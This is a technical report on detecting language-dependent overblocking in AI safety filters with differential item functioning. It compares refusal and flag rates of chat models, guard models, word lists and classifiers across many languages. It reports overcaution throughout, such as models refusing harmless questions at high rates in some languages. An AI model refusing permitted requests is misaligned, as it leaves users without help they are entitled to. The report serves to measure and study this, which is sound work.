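# Detecting language-dependent overblocking in safety filters with differential item functioning

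## What counts as overblocking, and why are raw block rates not enough?

A safety filter is any component that decides whether content passes. It may be a list of forbidden words, a classifier that scores text, a language model that labels messages for other programs, or a chat model's own tendency to refuse. Filters let some harmful content through, and they also overblock, meaning they block content that their own rules allow. Developers build and test most filters mainly in English, so speakers of other languages may experience more overblocking. In educational testing, an exam question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when it is harder for one group of candidates than for another group of equal ability. The statistics that detect DIF can also help check whether a filter treats comparable texts alike in two languages.

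### One request, four filters

Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot in English, "How do I kill a Python process?" Killing a process means forcing a stuck program to stop. A colleague in Madrid asks the same question in Spanish, "¿Cómo mato un proceso de Python?", where "mato" ("I kill") has the same technical sense. Both requests are harmless.

A word list blocks any message that contains a listed word. If "kill" is on the English list, the filter blocks the English request. The Spanish one may pass only because the list has the dictionary form *matar* and not *mato*. This kind of mismatch can affect a whole language. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested HurtLex, a lexicon of offensive words in more than fifty languages. Its Hindi entries are in Devanagari script, but the Hindi test sentences were in Latin letters, like much informal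 Hindi online, so the list matched none of them.

A moderation classifier gives each text a score, say from 0 to 1, and the operator blocks everything above a threshold. If the English training data included a lot of programming talk and the Spanish data used *matar* mostly in threats, the English request might score 0.2 and the Spanish one 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 would then block only the Spanish request.

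A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. An auditor must decide which of its labels count as a block. Qwen3Guard, an open family of guard models from 2025, has a "Controversial" label as well as an "Unsafe" one. When Sabadin and colleagues counted only "Unsafe" as a block, the smallest Qwen3Guard model blocked 40–50% of their harmless test sentences in ten of eleven languages. Counting "Controversial" as well raised that to 78–85%.

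A chat model may not output a separate label, in which case its refusal appears only in the text of its reply. Overblocking by a chat model is called over-refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test suite for over-refusal, separates full refusals from partial ones, in which a model first objects to the request and then answers it. Whether partial refusals count can change the total considerably. The original Llama 2 chat model, now long obsolete, fully refused 38% of the suite's harmless prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. The same counting problem applies to current models.

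### Harmless according to which policy?

A block counts as overblocking only relative to a stated policy. A rule against instructions for hurting people allows both Python requests, so a filter that enforces this rule overblocks if it blocks them. Other cases depend on how the policy is worded. Röttger and colleagues treat a question about blowing up a fake hospital in a film as harmless, but they grant that a developer might reasonably refuse violent requests in fictional settings, because fiction is an easy way around a model's safeguards. Under such a policy, refusing the question is correct. Sabadin and colleagues faced a similar problem and left out insults aimed at targets that hate speech rules do not protect, because the test suites label these insults non-hateful but a safety system might have good reason to flag them.

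Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, similarly divided the harmless prompts they generated into those that are safe to answer in full and those that call for a helpful answer that withholds certain details. They excluded the second group from the over-refusal rate.

The Python request is called a contrast item in this field, meaning a harmless text that shares words or subject with harmful ones. XSTest has 250 of them, all in English, including double meanings, figures of speech, video-game violence and questions about history. For most of them, Röttger and colleagues also wrote a harmful version by making the smallest edit that would turn the prompt harmful, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". Contrast items are useful because almost any filter will pass a question about the weather, so a test made of such questions would show no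 difference between filters or languages. However, the false positive rate on contrast items is far higher than the rate an ordinary user sees, so the 40–50% above does not mean that Qwen3Guard blocks nearly half of everyday messages.

### Two error rates, and why one is not enough

With the policy fixed, an auditor can compute two rates for each language:

- False positive rate = harmless items that the filter blocks ÷ all harmless items
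- Miss rate = harmful items that the filter lets through ÷ all harmful items

If a filter blocks 30 of 200 harmless Spanish items, its false positive rate in Spanish is 15%. This rate is calculated only from harmless items, so a filter that blocks nothing gets a perfect score of zero. Sabadin and colleagues measured error rates on both harmless and harmful sentences, using public test sentences that native-speaking experts had written or validated. The harmful sentences were implicit hate, meaning hateful statements without slurs, profanity or open insults.

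| Filter | Language | Harmless contrast items blocked | Implicit hate let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| HurtLex word list | English | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| HurtLex word list | Hindi in Latin script | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | English | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% |

Someone who looked only at the harmless items would conclude that both filters are kinder to Hindi speakers. For the word list this is an artefact of the script. The guard model is a more worrying case, because it is a capable current system and still has its lowest false positive rate of all eleven languages in the one where it misses the most hate. (All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops detection systems of its own, though they tested none of its products.)

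The miss rate alone is no better, since a filter that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. Although this report is about overblocking, a false positive rate is nearly impossible to interpret without the miss rate.

### What else can raise a block rate

Suppose the auditor has both rates, and the filter blocks 12% of harmless items in English and 33% in Spanish. Unequal treatment is one possible explanation for the gap, but there are several others.

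The Spanish texts may have been more severe, meaning closer to violating the policy. Severity varies a great deal even among texts that everyone agrees to call harmless. Neuwinger and colleagues made harmless prompts from two existing collections of harmful ones by replacing the words that carried the harm with innocuous words. The chat model Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5% of the harmless prompts made from one collection and 17.0% of those made from the other. The two sets also differ in the languages they cover (60 and 44), so subject matter may not explain the whole difference. Still, if an auditor's English items resembled the first set and the Spanish items the second, a filter with no sensitivity to language could show a gap of more than 13 percentage points. The same objection applies to the sentences in the table above, because the language versions test the same functions but are not translations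 of one another.

Translating every item from English is an imperfect remedy because a translation can change the meaning. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, had native speakers rate 945 translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali from MultiJail, a widely used set of mostly harmful prompts. About 11% had notable problems or worse. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", which made the request harmless. Bad translations explained little of the overall variation between languages, but they appeared among the most extreme items more often than chance would predict. A subtler risk is that a harmless prompt stops resembling a harmful one. A German translator would probably render the Python request with *beenden*, "to end". That translation is accurate and idiomatic, but without the violent word it is no longer a contrast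 item, and it gives the filter an easier test than the English version does.

People also disagree about what is harmless. Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts who were native or fluent speakers of eleven languages to check a sample of their prompts. The experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, often because a softened or fictional version still seemed harmful. On a sample like that, a model that always agreed with the experts would have a measured over-refusal rate of 35%. The researchers accept that their figures may overstate the real rate. Such disagreement can also be concentrated in one language. In the suite that Sabadin and colleagues used, native annotators labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless French sentences hateful, whereas the larger Qwen3Guard model blocked only 30% of them.

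Refusals by chat models are also hard to recognise. An automatic counter that looks for stock phrases is unreliable even in English. Röttger and colleagues found that theirs counted condolences for a dead hamster as a refusal because the reply opened with "I'm sorry". A counter with only English phrases would find hardly any refusals in Spanish replies.

Replies that miss the point are even harder to classify. In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) gave chat models 100 harmless prompts in English and in African languages. They labelled replies "deflected" if they neither answered nor refused, typically because the model seemed not to have understood. GPT-4o answered 42 of the English prompts, refused 45 and deflected 13. In Yorùbá it answered 27, refused 33 and deflected 40. The model was 12 points stricter in English by refusals alone, but 15 points stricter in Yorùbá if deflections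 count as refusals, as they may when a judge has only two labels to choose from.

Other researchers also guard against this confusion. In *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety project for African languages, raters are instructed to judge safety separately from language quality, and not to give a high safety rating to a reply that avoids harm only because it is incoherent. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports refusals of harmful and harmless prompts separately, because a gap between languages might reflect a general decline in following instructions. The size of the problem depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues found that only 2.2% of the Grok models' replies to a mostly harmful set of prompts showed incomprehension. However, the judges can also be unreliable. On harmful prompts, GPT-4.1's labels in Akinode and colleagues' study matched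 the majority of native speakers about 80% of the time in Swahili and 57% in Amharic.

Chance also widens gaps, particularly when an auditor compares many languages and reports the gap between the best and the worst. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a filter with a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, with 100 items per language. The expected gap between the best and worst language was 9.2 percentage points.

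### Impact and differential item functioning

Exam designers face the same problem. If one group of candidates does worse on a question, the question may be unfair, or the group may know less about the subject. Specialists call the raw difference between groups "impact". Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, a report for the American testing organisation ETS, separate impact from DIF and stress the need to "compare the comparable". The textbook chapter *Differential Item Functioning* lists the usual explanations for impact: a true difference in ability, questions that also measure something unintended, and irrelevant circumstances such as different test conditions. It does not count a true difference in ability as bias. For a filter, the equivalent of a true difference in ability is a real difference in severity between the texts.

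To illustrate the distinction with invented numbers, suppose independent raters sort 200 harmless items in each of three languages into mild and borderline groups, and the same filter then processes all 600.

| Language | Mild items blocked | Borderline items blocked | All items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8 of 160 (5%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |
| Spanish | 2 of 40 (5%) | 64 of 160 (40%) | 66 of 200 (33%) |
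| Italian | 19 of 190 (10%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |

The Spanish block rate is nearly three times the English one, yet the filter treats English and Spanish items of the same severity identically. The whole difference is impact, and it comes from the larger number of borderline texts in the Spanish set. Italian has the same overall rate as English and would pass any comparison of raw rates, although the filter blocks Italian items more often at both levels. (With only ten borderline items in Italian, a real auditor would want more data before believing the 50%.)

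DIF is the difference that remains between groups after this kind of matching. An exam board groups candidates by ability, usually using their total score, and checks whether equally able candidates from two groups have the same chance of answering a particular question correctly. If they don't, the question shows DIF, and specialists look for the cause, which may or may not be bias. For a filter, the groups are languages, and the comparison has to hold constant anything that may legitimately influence blocking, most importantly severity. Zhang and colleagues have already used DIF on language models, with mostly harmful prompts, to find those that are unusually hard to refuse safely in a particular language. Applying it to harmless text takes some adaptation, and matching is the difficult part because texts have no agreed severity score.

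## Do chat models refuse harmless requests more often outside English?

When given harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, most chat models that researchers have tested in both English and other languages refuse more often in English than in the average other language. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the focus on English in development put other languages at a disadvantage. There are large exceptions for particular combinations of model and language. Llama 3.3, for example, refuses 0.7% of such prompts in English and 27.8% in Dutch.

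None of the five relevant studies matches individual prompts on severity before comparing languages, so the gaps below measure impact, not DIF. A gap is stronger evidence that language affects refusals when the prompts were similar in the two languages, and the studies vary a lot in how similar their prompts were.

### The same hundred prompts in seven languages

The study closest to this question is by Akinode and colleagues, who took 100 harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, an English test set. Each harmless prompt in the set is paired with a similar harmful one. For example, a request for tips on getting an edge in online exams is paired with a request for tips on cheating in them. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the prompts into Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yorùbá. Eight chat models then replied to every prompt, and GPT-4.1 sorted the replies into answers,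 refusals and deflections. The averages below cover the six African languages but not English.

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, African average (range) | Answered, English | Answered, African average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45% | 41% (26–49) | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72% | 59% (45–68) | 16% | 24% |
| Grok 3 | 32% | 31% (23–42) | 51% | 37% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52% | 44% (39–49) | 41% | 41% |
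| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 24% (15–41) | 47% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 42% (32–49) | 38% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46% | 38% (26–45) | 41% | 30% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 48% | 39% (26–48) | 41% | 28% |

All eight models refused at least slightly more often in English than their average across the African languages. An African language had a higher refusal rate than English in only 9 of the 48 comparisons, and the largest of those gaps was 10 points (Grok 3 in Hausa). With 100 prompts per language, chance can easily produce a gap of that size.

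Akinode and colleagues see no clear separation between English and the African languages in refusals. That reading is reasonable because several of the gaps are small, and because all eight models answered the same 100 prompts, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than if each had answered different ones. The data do rule out a large general increase in refusals when prompts are written in an African language, at least for these models and prompts.

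The share of deflections rose outside English for every model, from 11% to an average of 32% for DeepSeek 3.2 and from 12% to 39% for Claude Haiku 4.5. As a result, six of the eight models answered fewer harmless requests in the African languages even though they refused fewer. Speakers of these languages get worse service, but overblocking does not account for most of the shortfall. By contrast, GPT-5.2 refused so many prompts in English that it answered more in the African languages.

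The 72% refusal rate for GPT-5.2 is surprisingly high. It is based on GPT-4.1's labels, which native speakers checked only on harmful prompts in African languages.

### Eight open models in sixty languages

Neuwinger and colleagues cover far more languages. For this test, they turned 200 harmful English prompts into translated templates and filled them with innocuous content, which gave 29,598 harmless prompts in 60 languages, or about 490 per language. They used OpenAI's guard model GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B to classify replies as refusals or not.

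Their results include English, so it is possible to count how many of the other 59 languages have a higher refusal rate:

| Model | English | Average over languages | Lowest | Highest | Languages above English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 3.5% | 0.9% (Nepali) | 8.8% (Chinese) | 13 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.1% | 3.2% | 1.0% (Bosnian, Tagalog) | 6.1% (Latvian) | 16 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.3% | 31.8% | 17.4% (Amharic) | 38.9% (Japanese) | 9 |
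| Olmo-3.1-32B | 11.7% | 4.6% | 0.0% (Armenian) | 13.1% (Chinese) | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.7% | 7.7% | 0.0% (Amharic) | 27.8% (Dutch) | 56 |
| Apertus-8B | 20.9% | 10.2% | 0.0% (Yorùbá) | 23.3% (French) | 1 |
| Apertus-70B | 15.2% | 5.3% | 0.0% (Hausa, Yorùbá) | 11.8% (French, Russian) | 0 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 33.0% | 25.1% | 0.0% (Hausa) | 41.0% (Chinese) | 4 |

Llama refused harmless requests much more often outside English, but Apertus-70B, from a Swiss family of open models, refused them more often in English than in any other language, so an audit's conclusion would depend on which of the two it tested.

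The ranking of languages by refusal rate also varies from model to model. Olmo refused 13.1% of the Chinese prompts and 2.1% of the Arabic ones, while Llama refused 2.3% and 6.4%. Llama refused most often in Dutch, yet each of the other seven models refused less in Dutch than in English. If the Dutch prompts had been more severe, the other models should have refused more of them too. Chinese came closest to showing an effect shared across models, with five of the eight refusing more than in English, though three of those did so by less than two percentage points.

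Some of these differences are noise. With about 490 prompts per language and a refusal rate near 4%, two languages can differ by 2.5 points by chance, and by more here because many prompts share a template. Most of the gaps for Qwen and Gemma are within this margin, but Llama's 27-point gap in Dutch is far outside it.

The prompts are also less alike than translations would be. They share templates, but the filler words differ by language, and a judge model discarded prompts that still looked harmful, so the sets differ in content and size. The quality of the labels may differ too. The safety experts who checked samples of harmful and harmless prompts endorsed 79 of 80 labels in English and 79 of 80 in German, but only 24 of 40 in Croatian and 22 of 40 in Greek. (Each language had only one or two raters, so this could reflect the raters as much as the prompts.)

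German is therefore the cleanest comparison with English, and refusal rates still differ in both directions. Llama's rate rose from 0.7% in English to 5.5% in German, while Olmo's fell from 11.7% to 4.4% and Apertus-70B's from 15.2% to 7.8%. The rates for Qwen and GPT-OSS barely changed. In Greek, harmful content remaining in the "harmless" prompts should have raised refusal rates, but seven of the eight models still refused less often than in English.

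The near-zero refusal rates in Hausa, Yorùbá and Zulu are weaker evidence that models accept harmless requests in those languages. Neuwinger and colleagues scored every reply in this test, including broken ones. In a companion test, Apertus-70B fell into repetitive loops on most Amharic prompts. A judge is unlikely to label a loop as a refusal, so a model that can hardly write a language may still have a low refusal rate in it.

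### Refusals of harmless and harmful prompts move together

The same study also filled its templates with harmful words, so the two kinds of error can be compared. The table shows the two models whose refusal rates on harmless prompts differ most clearly from their English rates, one higher and one lower. "Harmful answered" is the share of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer.

| Language | Llama: harmless refused | Llama: harmful answered | Olmo: harmless refused | Olmo: harmful answered |
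|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.7% | 8.0% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| German | 5.5% | 1.3% | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| Dutch | 27.8% | 0.4% | 3.9% | 6.6% |
| Chinese | 2.3% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 3.0% |
| Arabic | 6.4% | 3.4% | 2.1% | 13.9% |
| Japanese | 0.7% | 14.5% | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| Yorùbá | 0.3% | 16.0% | 1.7% | 16.8% |

In languages where Llama refused more harmless prompts, it tended to answer fewer harmful ones. In Dutch it refused more than a quarter of the harmless prompts and answered almost none of the harmful ones. In Japanese it almost never refused a harmless prompt but answered one harmful prompt in seven. This is what one would expect if the model had a single underlying tendency to refuse that varied in strength by language. Olmo shows a similar trade-off but is strictest in English and Chinese.

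Strictness cannot be the whole explanation, however. Olmo refused more of the harmless prompts in Japanese than in German, but it also answered more of the harmful ones, so it seems to be worse at telling the two apart in Japanese. In a language such as Yorùbá, poor comprehension could lower refusals of harmless and harmful prompts alike.

Olmo refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts in English as in German, but it also gave almost no unsafe answers in English. English speakers who use Olmo therefore get more protection but also more refusals of harmless requests. The same is true of Dutch speakers who use Llama.

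### Plain questions in twelve South Asian languages

The harmless prompts discussed so far were all contrast items. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) used easier ones. Native speakers translated its 125 harmless control prompts, such as a question about the capital of Kerala, from English into twelve languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Punjabi and Urdu. Ten models replied, and GPT-4o labelled each reply safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Bilingual annotators checked a 5% sample of all replies. For the harmless prompts, their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

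A model has no good reason to refuse questions like these. GPT-4o Mini and Grok 3 had the lowest refusal rates, but Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of the Punjabi prompts, or 77 of 125. The ten highest rates were:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Punjabi 61.6%, Bengali 30.4%, Odia 24.0% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Hindi 33.6%, Malayalam 26.4%, Marathi 23.2%, Nepali 22.4%, Gujarati 22.4%, Bengali 21.6% |
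| Llama 4 | Telugu 23.2% |

The tenth-highest rate was 21.6%, so Mistral must have refused at most that share of requests in each of its nine other languages. Its Punjabi rate is therefore at least 40 points above most of its other rates. Llama 4 appears in the list only for Telugu.

A shortage of training data does not explain the order of the languages either. Qwen refused most often in Hindi, which has more digital text than most of the other eleven languages, and less often in Odia, which has much less than Hindi.

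Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report no refusal rate for the English versions of these prompts, so their figures cannot show whether models refuse more often outside English. They show only that one model can have very different refusal rates in neighbouring languages. The most extreme figures also come from small, old models that performed poorly in general. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-4o, which counted factual errors as unsafe, judged only 13% of Mistral's replies and 5% of Qwen's to be safe. Mistral may have refused some of the Punjabi prompts because it could not understand them.

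### Different texts in each language

The two remaining studies used different texts in different languages, which makes their raw gaps harder to interpret.

Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaSafe*, assembled 45,000 test items in twelve languages, from English and Russian to Malay and Bengali. Some are native writing and some are translations, many of them adapted to the local culture. The researchers tested nine models, all of them now old, and gave each an "oversensitivity rate", the average of two quite different measurements:

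- In a multiple-choice test, the model sees five prompts and picks out the unsafe ones. Picking a harmless prompt is a false positive.
- In an ordinary conversation, the model receives a harmless prompt that looks risky, and may refuse it. A keyword filter and a small language model identify the refusals.

A model could do badly on the first and well on the second, since recognising a risky subject is different from refusing to discuss it. The multiple-choice part also uses severity weights chosen by the researchers. Selecting a prompt of "potential harm" counts as 0.4 of a false positive, so the false positive rate does not depend only on harmless content.

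With those reservations, the study contains a clear case of extra caution outside English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had high oversensitivity rates in Arabic and Thai, but it also handled harmful content better in those languages. Its vulnerability score, where lower is safer, was 7.0 in Arabic and 5.9 in Thai, against 14.0 in English. This combination, which Llama also shows in Dutch, suggests that the model is stricter overall in those languages. Ning and colleagues suggest that its safety training lacked borderline examples in Arabic and Thai that could have taught it where to stop refusing. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

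In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts to remove the toxicity while keeping the meaning. The request is harmless even though the posts are harmful, so a refusal is overblocking under any policy that permits such rewriting. Another language model, Phi-4, labelled the replies, and the researchers also counted unrequested moralising as a refusal.

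One study used about 47,000 English posts from three datasets, and a separate dataset of between 4,000 and 140,000 posts for each of French, Spanish, German, Chinese and Korean. Refusal rates were lower in most of the other languages than in English, and lowest in Chinese.

On its own, this shows very little, because refusal rates depend so much on the dataset. Within English, Mixtral refused 3.7% of the posts in one dataset and 32.5% of those in another. The second dataset names many more social groups, and the models were especially likely to refuse to rewrite posts about nationality, religion and politics. If one language's dataset contained fewer such posts, a model would refuse less often in that language even if it treated both languages identically.

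Im and colleagues provide better evidence from their test of a remedy for refusals. They translated English posts into Chinese, had the model rewrite them in Chinese, and translated the results back. Refusals fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. Since the posts were the same, a difference between datasets cannot explain the drop. Translation might have softened the posts, but the researchers report that toxicity scores and swear word frequency stayed comparable to the original.

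Models were more lenient in Chinese when asked to rewrite hate speech, but five of the eight models in the sixty-language test refused more often in Chinese than in English. The two studies used different models and different tasks, and either difference could explain the reversal. Either way, an auditor who finds that models are stricter in Chinese in one setting cannot safely assume the same in another.

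### Do newer models still differ between languages?

The newest proprietary models in these studies are GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.8, all in the African-language test, which also includes the earlier GPT-4o and Grok 3. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 45% to 72% in English and from an average of 41% to 59% in the African languages. Between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, they rose from 32% to 52% in English and from 31% to 44% in the African languages. Both companies' models refused harmless prompts more often in English than in the African languages, and the gap was wider in the newer models.

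Anthropic's two models also differed. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41% of the harmless prompts in English and an average of 24% in the African languages, a gap of about 17 points, while the gap for Claude Opus 4.8 was about 4 points. Among the open models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 stayed within a few points of their English rates in nearly every language, but Apertus-v1.5 refused 41% of the prompts in Chinese and none in Hausa.

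The evidence suggests that refusal rates for harmless requests vary by model and language rather than rising generally outside English. When a model does refuse more in another language, as Llama 3.3 does in Dutch, neither the size of the language nor the behaviour of other models would have predicted it. An auditor has to test each model in each language, and probably again when the developer releases a new version.

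## Do moderation classifiers flag harmless text more often in some languages?

Some do, depending mostly on the kind of filter. In a test of five open systems in eleven languages, a word list and a toxicity classifier flagged harmless text at clearly different rates across languages. Three guard models flagged a lot of harmless text in every language, but with one exception the differences between languages were no larger than chance would produce. These models differed between languages mainly in how much hate speech they missed. Among commercial services, the clearest evidence concerns Google's Perspective API, which in 2022 and 2023 gave German text higher toxicity scores than English translations of the same text.

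Classifiers and guard models are in one respect easier to audit than chat models, because they return a label or a score and auditors don't have to decide whether an evasive reply counts as a refusal.

### Five filters in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues built the eleven-language test from sentences in HateCheck, an English test suite published in 2021, and Multilingual HateCheck, which extended it to ten more languages in 2022. Both suites consist of short sentences that each test one specific ability, rather than samples of real posts. For example, "We fought hard for queer rights" is used to check whether a filter can tell a reclaimed slur from an insult that uses the same word.

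Sabadin and colleagues used two kinds of case:

- Harmless contrast cases, of which there are 882 to 973 per language. These sentences mention a social group, quote hate speech in order to oppose it, negate a hateful statement, or swear without attacking anyone. The English suite also has reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs.
- Implicit hate, with 138 to 145 cases per language.

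The filters were the HurtLex word list, a toxicity classifier with a threshold of 0.5, two sizes of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard model trained on all eleven languages. For Qwen3Guard, only the "Unsafe" label counts as a flag here. The guard models processed all the implicit hate but, in most languages, only a sample of about 420 harmless cases.

Each cell below gives the percentage of harmless cases flagged, then the percentage of implicit hate missed.

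| Language | Word list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7 / 60.7 | 51.8 / 42.1 | 41.3 / 15.0 | 26.2 / 8.6 | 60.7 / 0.7 |
| Mandarin | 41.5 / 54.3 | 61.8 / 18.6 | 40.0 / 27.9 | 23.0 / 24.3 | 61.2 / 5.7 |
| Spanish | 36.5 / 62.9 | 55.7 / 29.3 | 48.9 / 19.3 | 30.5 / 9.3 | 63.5 / 4.3 |
| Italian | 32.5 / 75.0 | 46.5 / 38.6 | 49.0 / 24.3 | 26.1 / 11.4 | 59.1 / 1.4 |
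| Dutch | 30.8 / 67.1 | 39.1 / 37.1 | 45.7 / 25.7 | 25.1 / 10.0 | 58.9 / 2.1 |
| German | 30.6 / 83.4 | 51.8 / 40.0 | 49.9 / 33.1 | 31.0 / 15.9 | 65.4 / 5.5 |
| Portuguese | 29.0 / 75.4 | 57.8 / 24.6 | 43.8 / 28.3 | 25.6 / 12.3 | 63.6 / 3.6 |
| French | 21.1 / 73.6 | 41.9 / 54.3 | 42.0 / 25.0 | 30.3 / 12.1 | 63.0 / 5.0 |
| Polish | 13.6 / 85.0 | 40.7 / 45.7 | 43.5 / 42.1 | 31.1 / 18.6 | 63.9 / 2.9 |
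| Arabic | 4.3 / 100.0 | 43.9 / 51.7 | 43.4 / 49.7 | 28.7 / 63.4 | 69.0 / 15.9 |
| Hindi (Latin script) | 0.0 / 100.0 | 57.7 / 18.6 | 22.7 / 72.1 | 19.9 / 77.1 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

The word list overblocks wherever it has enough matching vocabulary. It flagged more than half of the harmless English cases but only 4.3% of the Arabic ones, and in Arabic it also missed every case of implicit hate. Across the eleven languages, its two error rates have a rank correlation of −0.91. (At −1, the order of the languages by false positives would be exactly the reverse of their order by misses.)

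When the list caught implicit hate, it was largely because the sentence named a group with a word such as "gay" or "black", and the same words caused its false positives. A longer list does not solve this. Sabadin and colleagues had removed very common words, such as "people" in English. With those words restored, the list missed less of the implicit hate in English (45.7%) but flagged 70.2% of the harmless cases.

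The toxicity classifier is a trained model that does not depend on a fixed vocabulary, but its scores still differ by language. Its typical score for a harmless case was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. Because the threshold was 0.5 in every language, the classifier produced fewer false positives in French than in Portuguese but missed more than twice the share of harmful cases.

The classifier flagged 41.9% of the harmless cases in French and 57.8% in Portuguese, a gap of 16 percentage points. The median scores for the two languages make the difference look larger, probably because most sentences score near 0 or near 1. The median is then close to 0 if slightly fewer than half of the sentences score high, and close to 1 if slightly more than half do.

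The absence of Portuguese from the classifier's training languages does not by itself explain the high scores. Dutch and Polish were also absent, and they had the lowest false positive rates.

An operator could set a separate threshold for each language to even out the false positives, but the classifier would still be poor at telling implicit hate from harmless text. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often the classifier gives a randomly chosen case of implicit hate a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. Random scoring would do this 50% of the time. The classifier did it 52% of the time in English and 64% in romanised Hindi, its best language.

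### Guard models overblock evenly but protect unevenly

For each filter, Sabadin and colleagues estimated how large a gap chance alone would produce between its best and worst languages. The figures below are in percentage points.

| Filter | Gap in harmless cases flagged | Expected by chance | Gap in implicit hate missed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7 | 8.5 | 45.7 | 19.7 |
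| Toxicity classifier | 22.6 | 10.1 | 35.7 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, without Hindi | 9.9 | 11.6 | 34.7 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 11.2 | 11.6 | 68.6 | 23.5 |
| PolyGuard | 12.3 | 12.6 | 39.3 | 12.7 |

For all three guard models, the gap in false positives between languages is about what chance would produce, while the gap in misses is much larger. The exception is the smallest model in Hindi, where its false positive rate was only about half as high as in the other languages.

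This result does not prove that the guard models treat harmless text equally across languages. Many sentences share a template, and a filter tends to treat such sentences alike, so several hundred of them provide much less information than the same number of unrelated sentences would. Large gaps can therefore arise by chance. The test would detect a difference as large as the word list's, but it could easily miss a real difference of seven or eight points between two languages.

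The larger Qwen3Guard model had fewer false positives than the smaller one in all eleven languages, but it was little or no better at detecting hate in two of them. In the other nine, the average share of pairs ranked correctly rose from 65% with the smaller model to 81% with the larger. In Arabic it rose only from 55% to 59%, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 54%. Native speakers who had labelled the same cases scored 86% in Arabic and 92% in Hindi on a comparable measure, so the sentences were not unusually obscure.

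PolyGuard is the strictest of the guard models. It missed at most 5.7% of the implicit hate in languages other than Arabic and Hindi, but it flagged well over half of the harmless cases in every language. Its false positive rate was highest in Arabic, at 69.0%, where it also missed 15.9% of the implicit hate. Sabadin and colleagues conclude that both kinds of error occur together in Arabic.

PolyGuard's extra misses of harmful text in Arabic are more than chance would explain, even with Hindi left out. Its false positive rate in Arabic, however, is only 3.6 points above its rate in German, and the range across all languages is no wider than chance would produce. It is safer to conclude that PolyGuard overblocks heavily in every language and protects Arabic speakers less well than most.

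All these rates come from an unusual use of guard models. Developers train these models to judge what people ask a chatbot under a broad safety policy, but here the models received isolated statements about social groups as user requests. The smallest model flagged about 65% of the sentences that quoted or referred to hate to oppose it. A system designed to moderate social media might do better. The suites also cover no language with very little digital text, and HateCheck may have been in the training data of some filters.

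The researchers have a commercial interest in finding that existing filters classify text by its wording, because they have ties to Tuteliq, which develops systems designed to detect harmful behaviour rather than harmful words. But they released their code and the output for every case, so others can check the figures.

### The choice of test matters more than the language

The same guard models flag far less harmless text on another multilingual test. For *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted safety rules from 17 official AI laws, drafts and guidelines, then had language models write test items directly in 13 language settings, including Arabic, Japanese, Turkish and both European and Canadian French.

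The test has simple and complex queries. The pipeline makes a simple harmless query by changing a harmful one just enough to comply with the rule. A complex harmless query discusses a forbidden practice at length but asks for something legitimate, such as help complying with the law. Each cell gives the percentage of harmless items flagged, then the percentage of harmful items missed. The HateCheck column gives the range over the eleven languages.

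| Guard model | HateCheck suites | BabelSafe, simple | BabelSafe, complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 23–50 / 15–72 | 12 / 52 | 2 / 95 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 20–31 / 9–77 | 6 / 56 | 0 / 96 |
| PolyGuard | 57–69 / 1–40 | 22 / 33 | 2 / 79 |

PolyGuard's false positive rate falls from about 60% on the HateCheck suites to 22% on BabelSafe's simple queries and 2% on its complex ones. These drops are much larger than any difference between languages within the HateCheck suites. The models flag hardly any of the complex queries, harmful or harmless, so the lower rates don't mean that they classify BabelSafe queries accurately.

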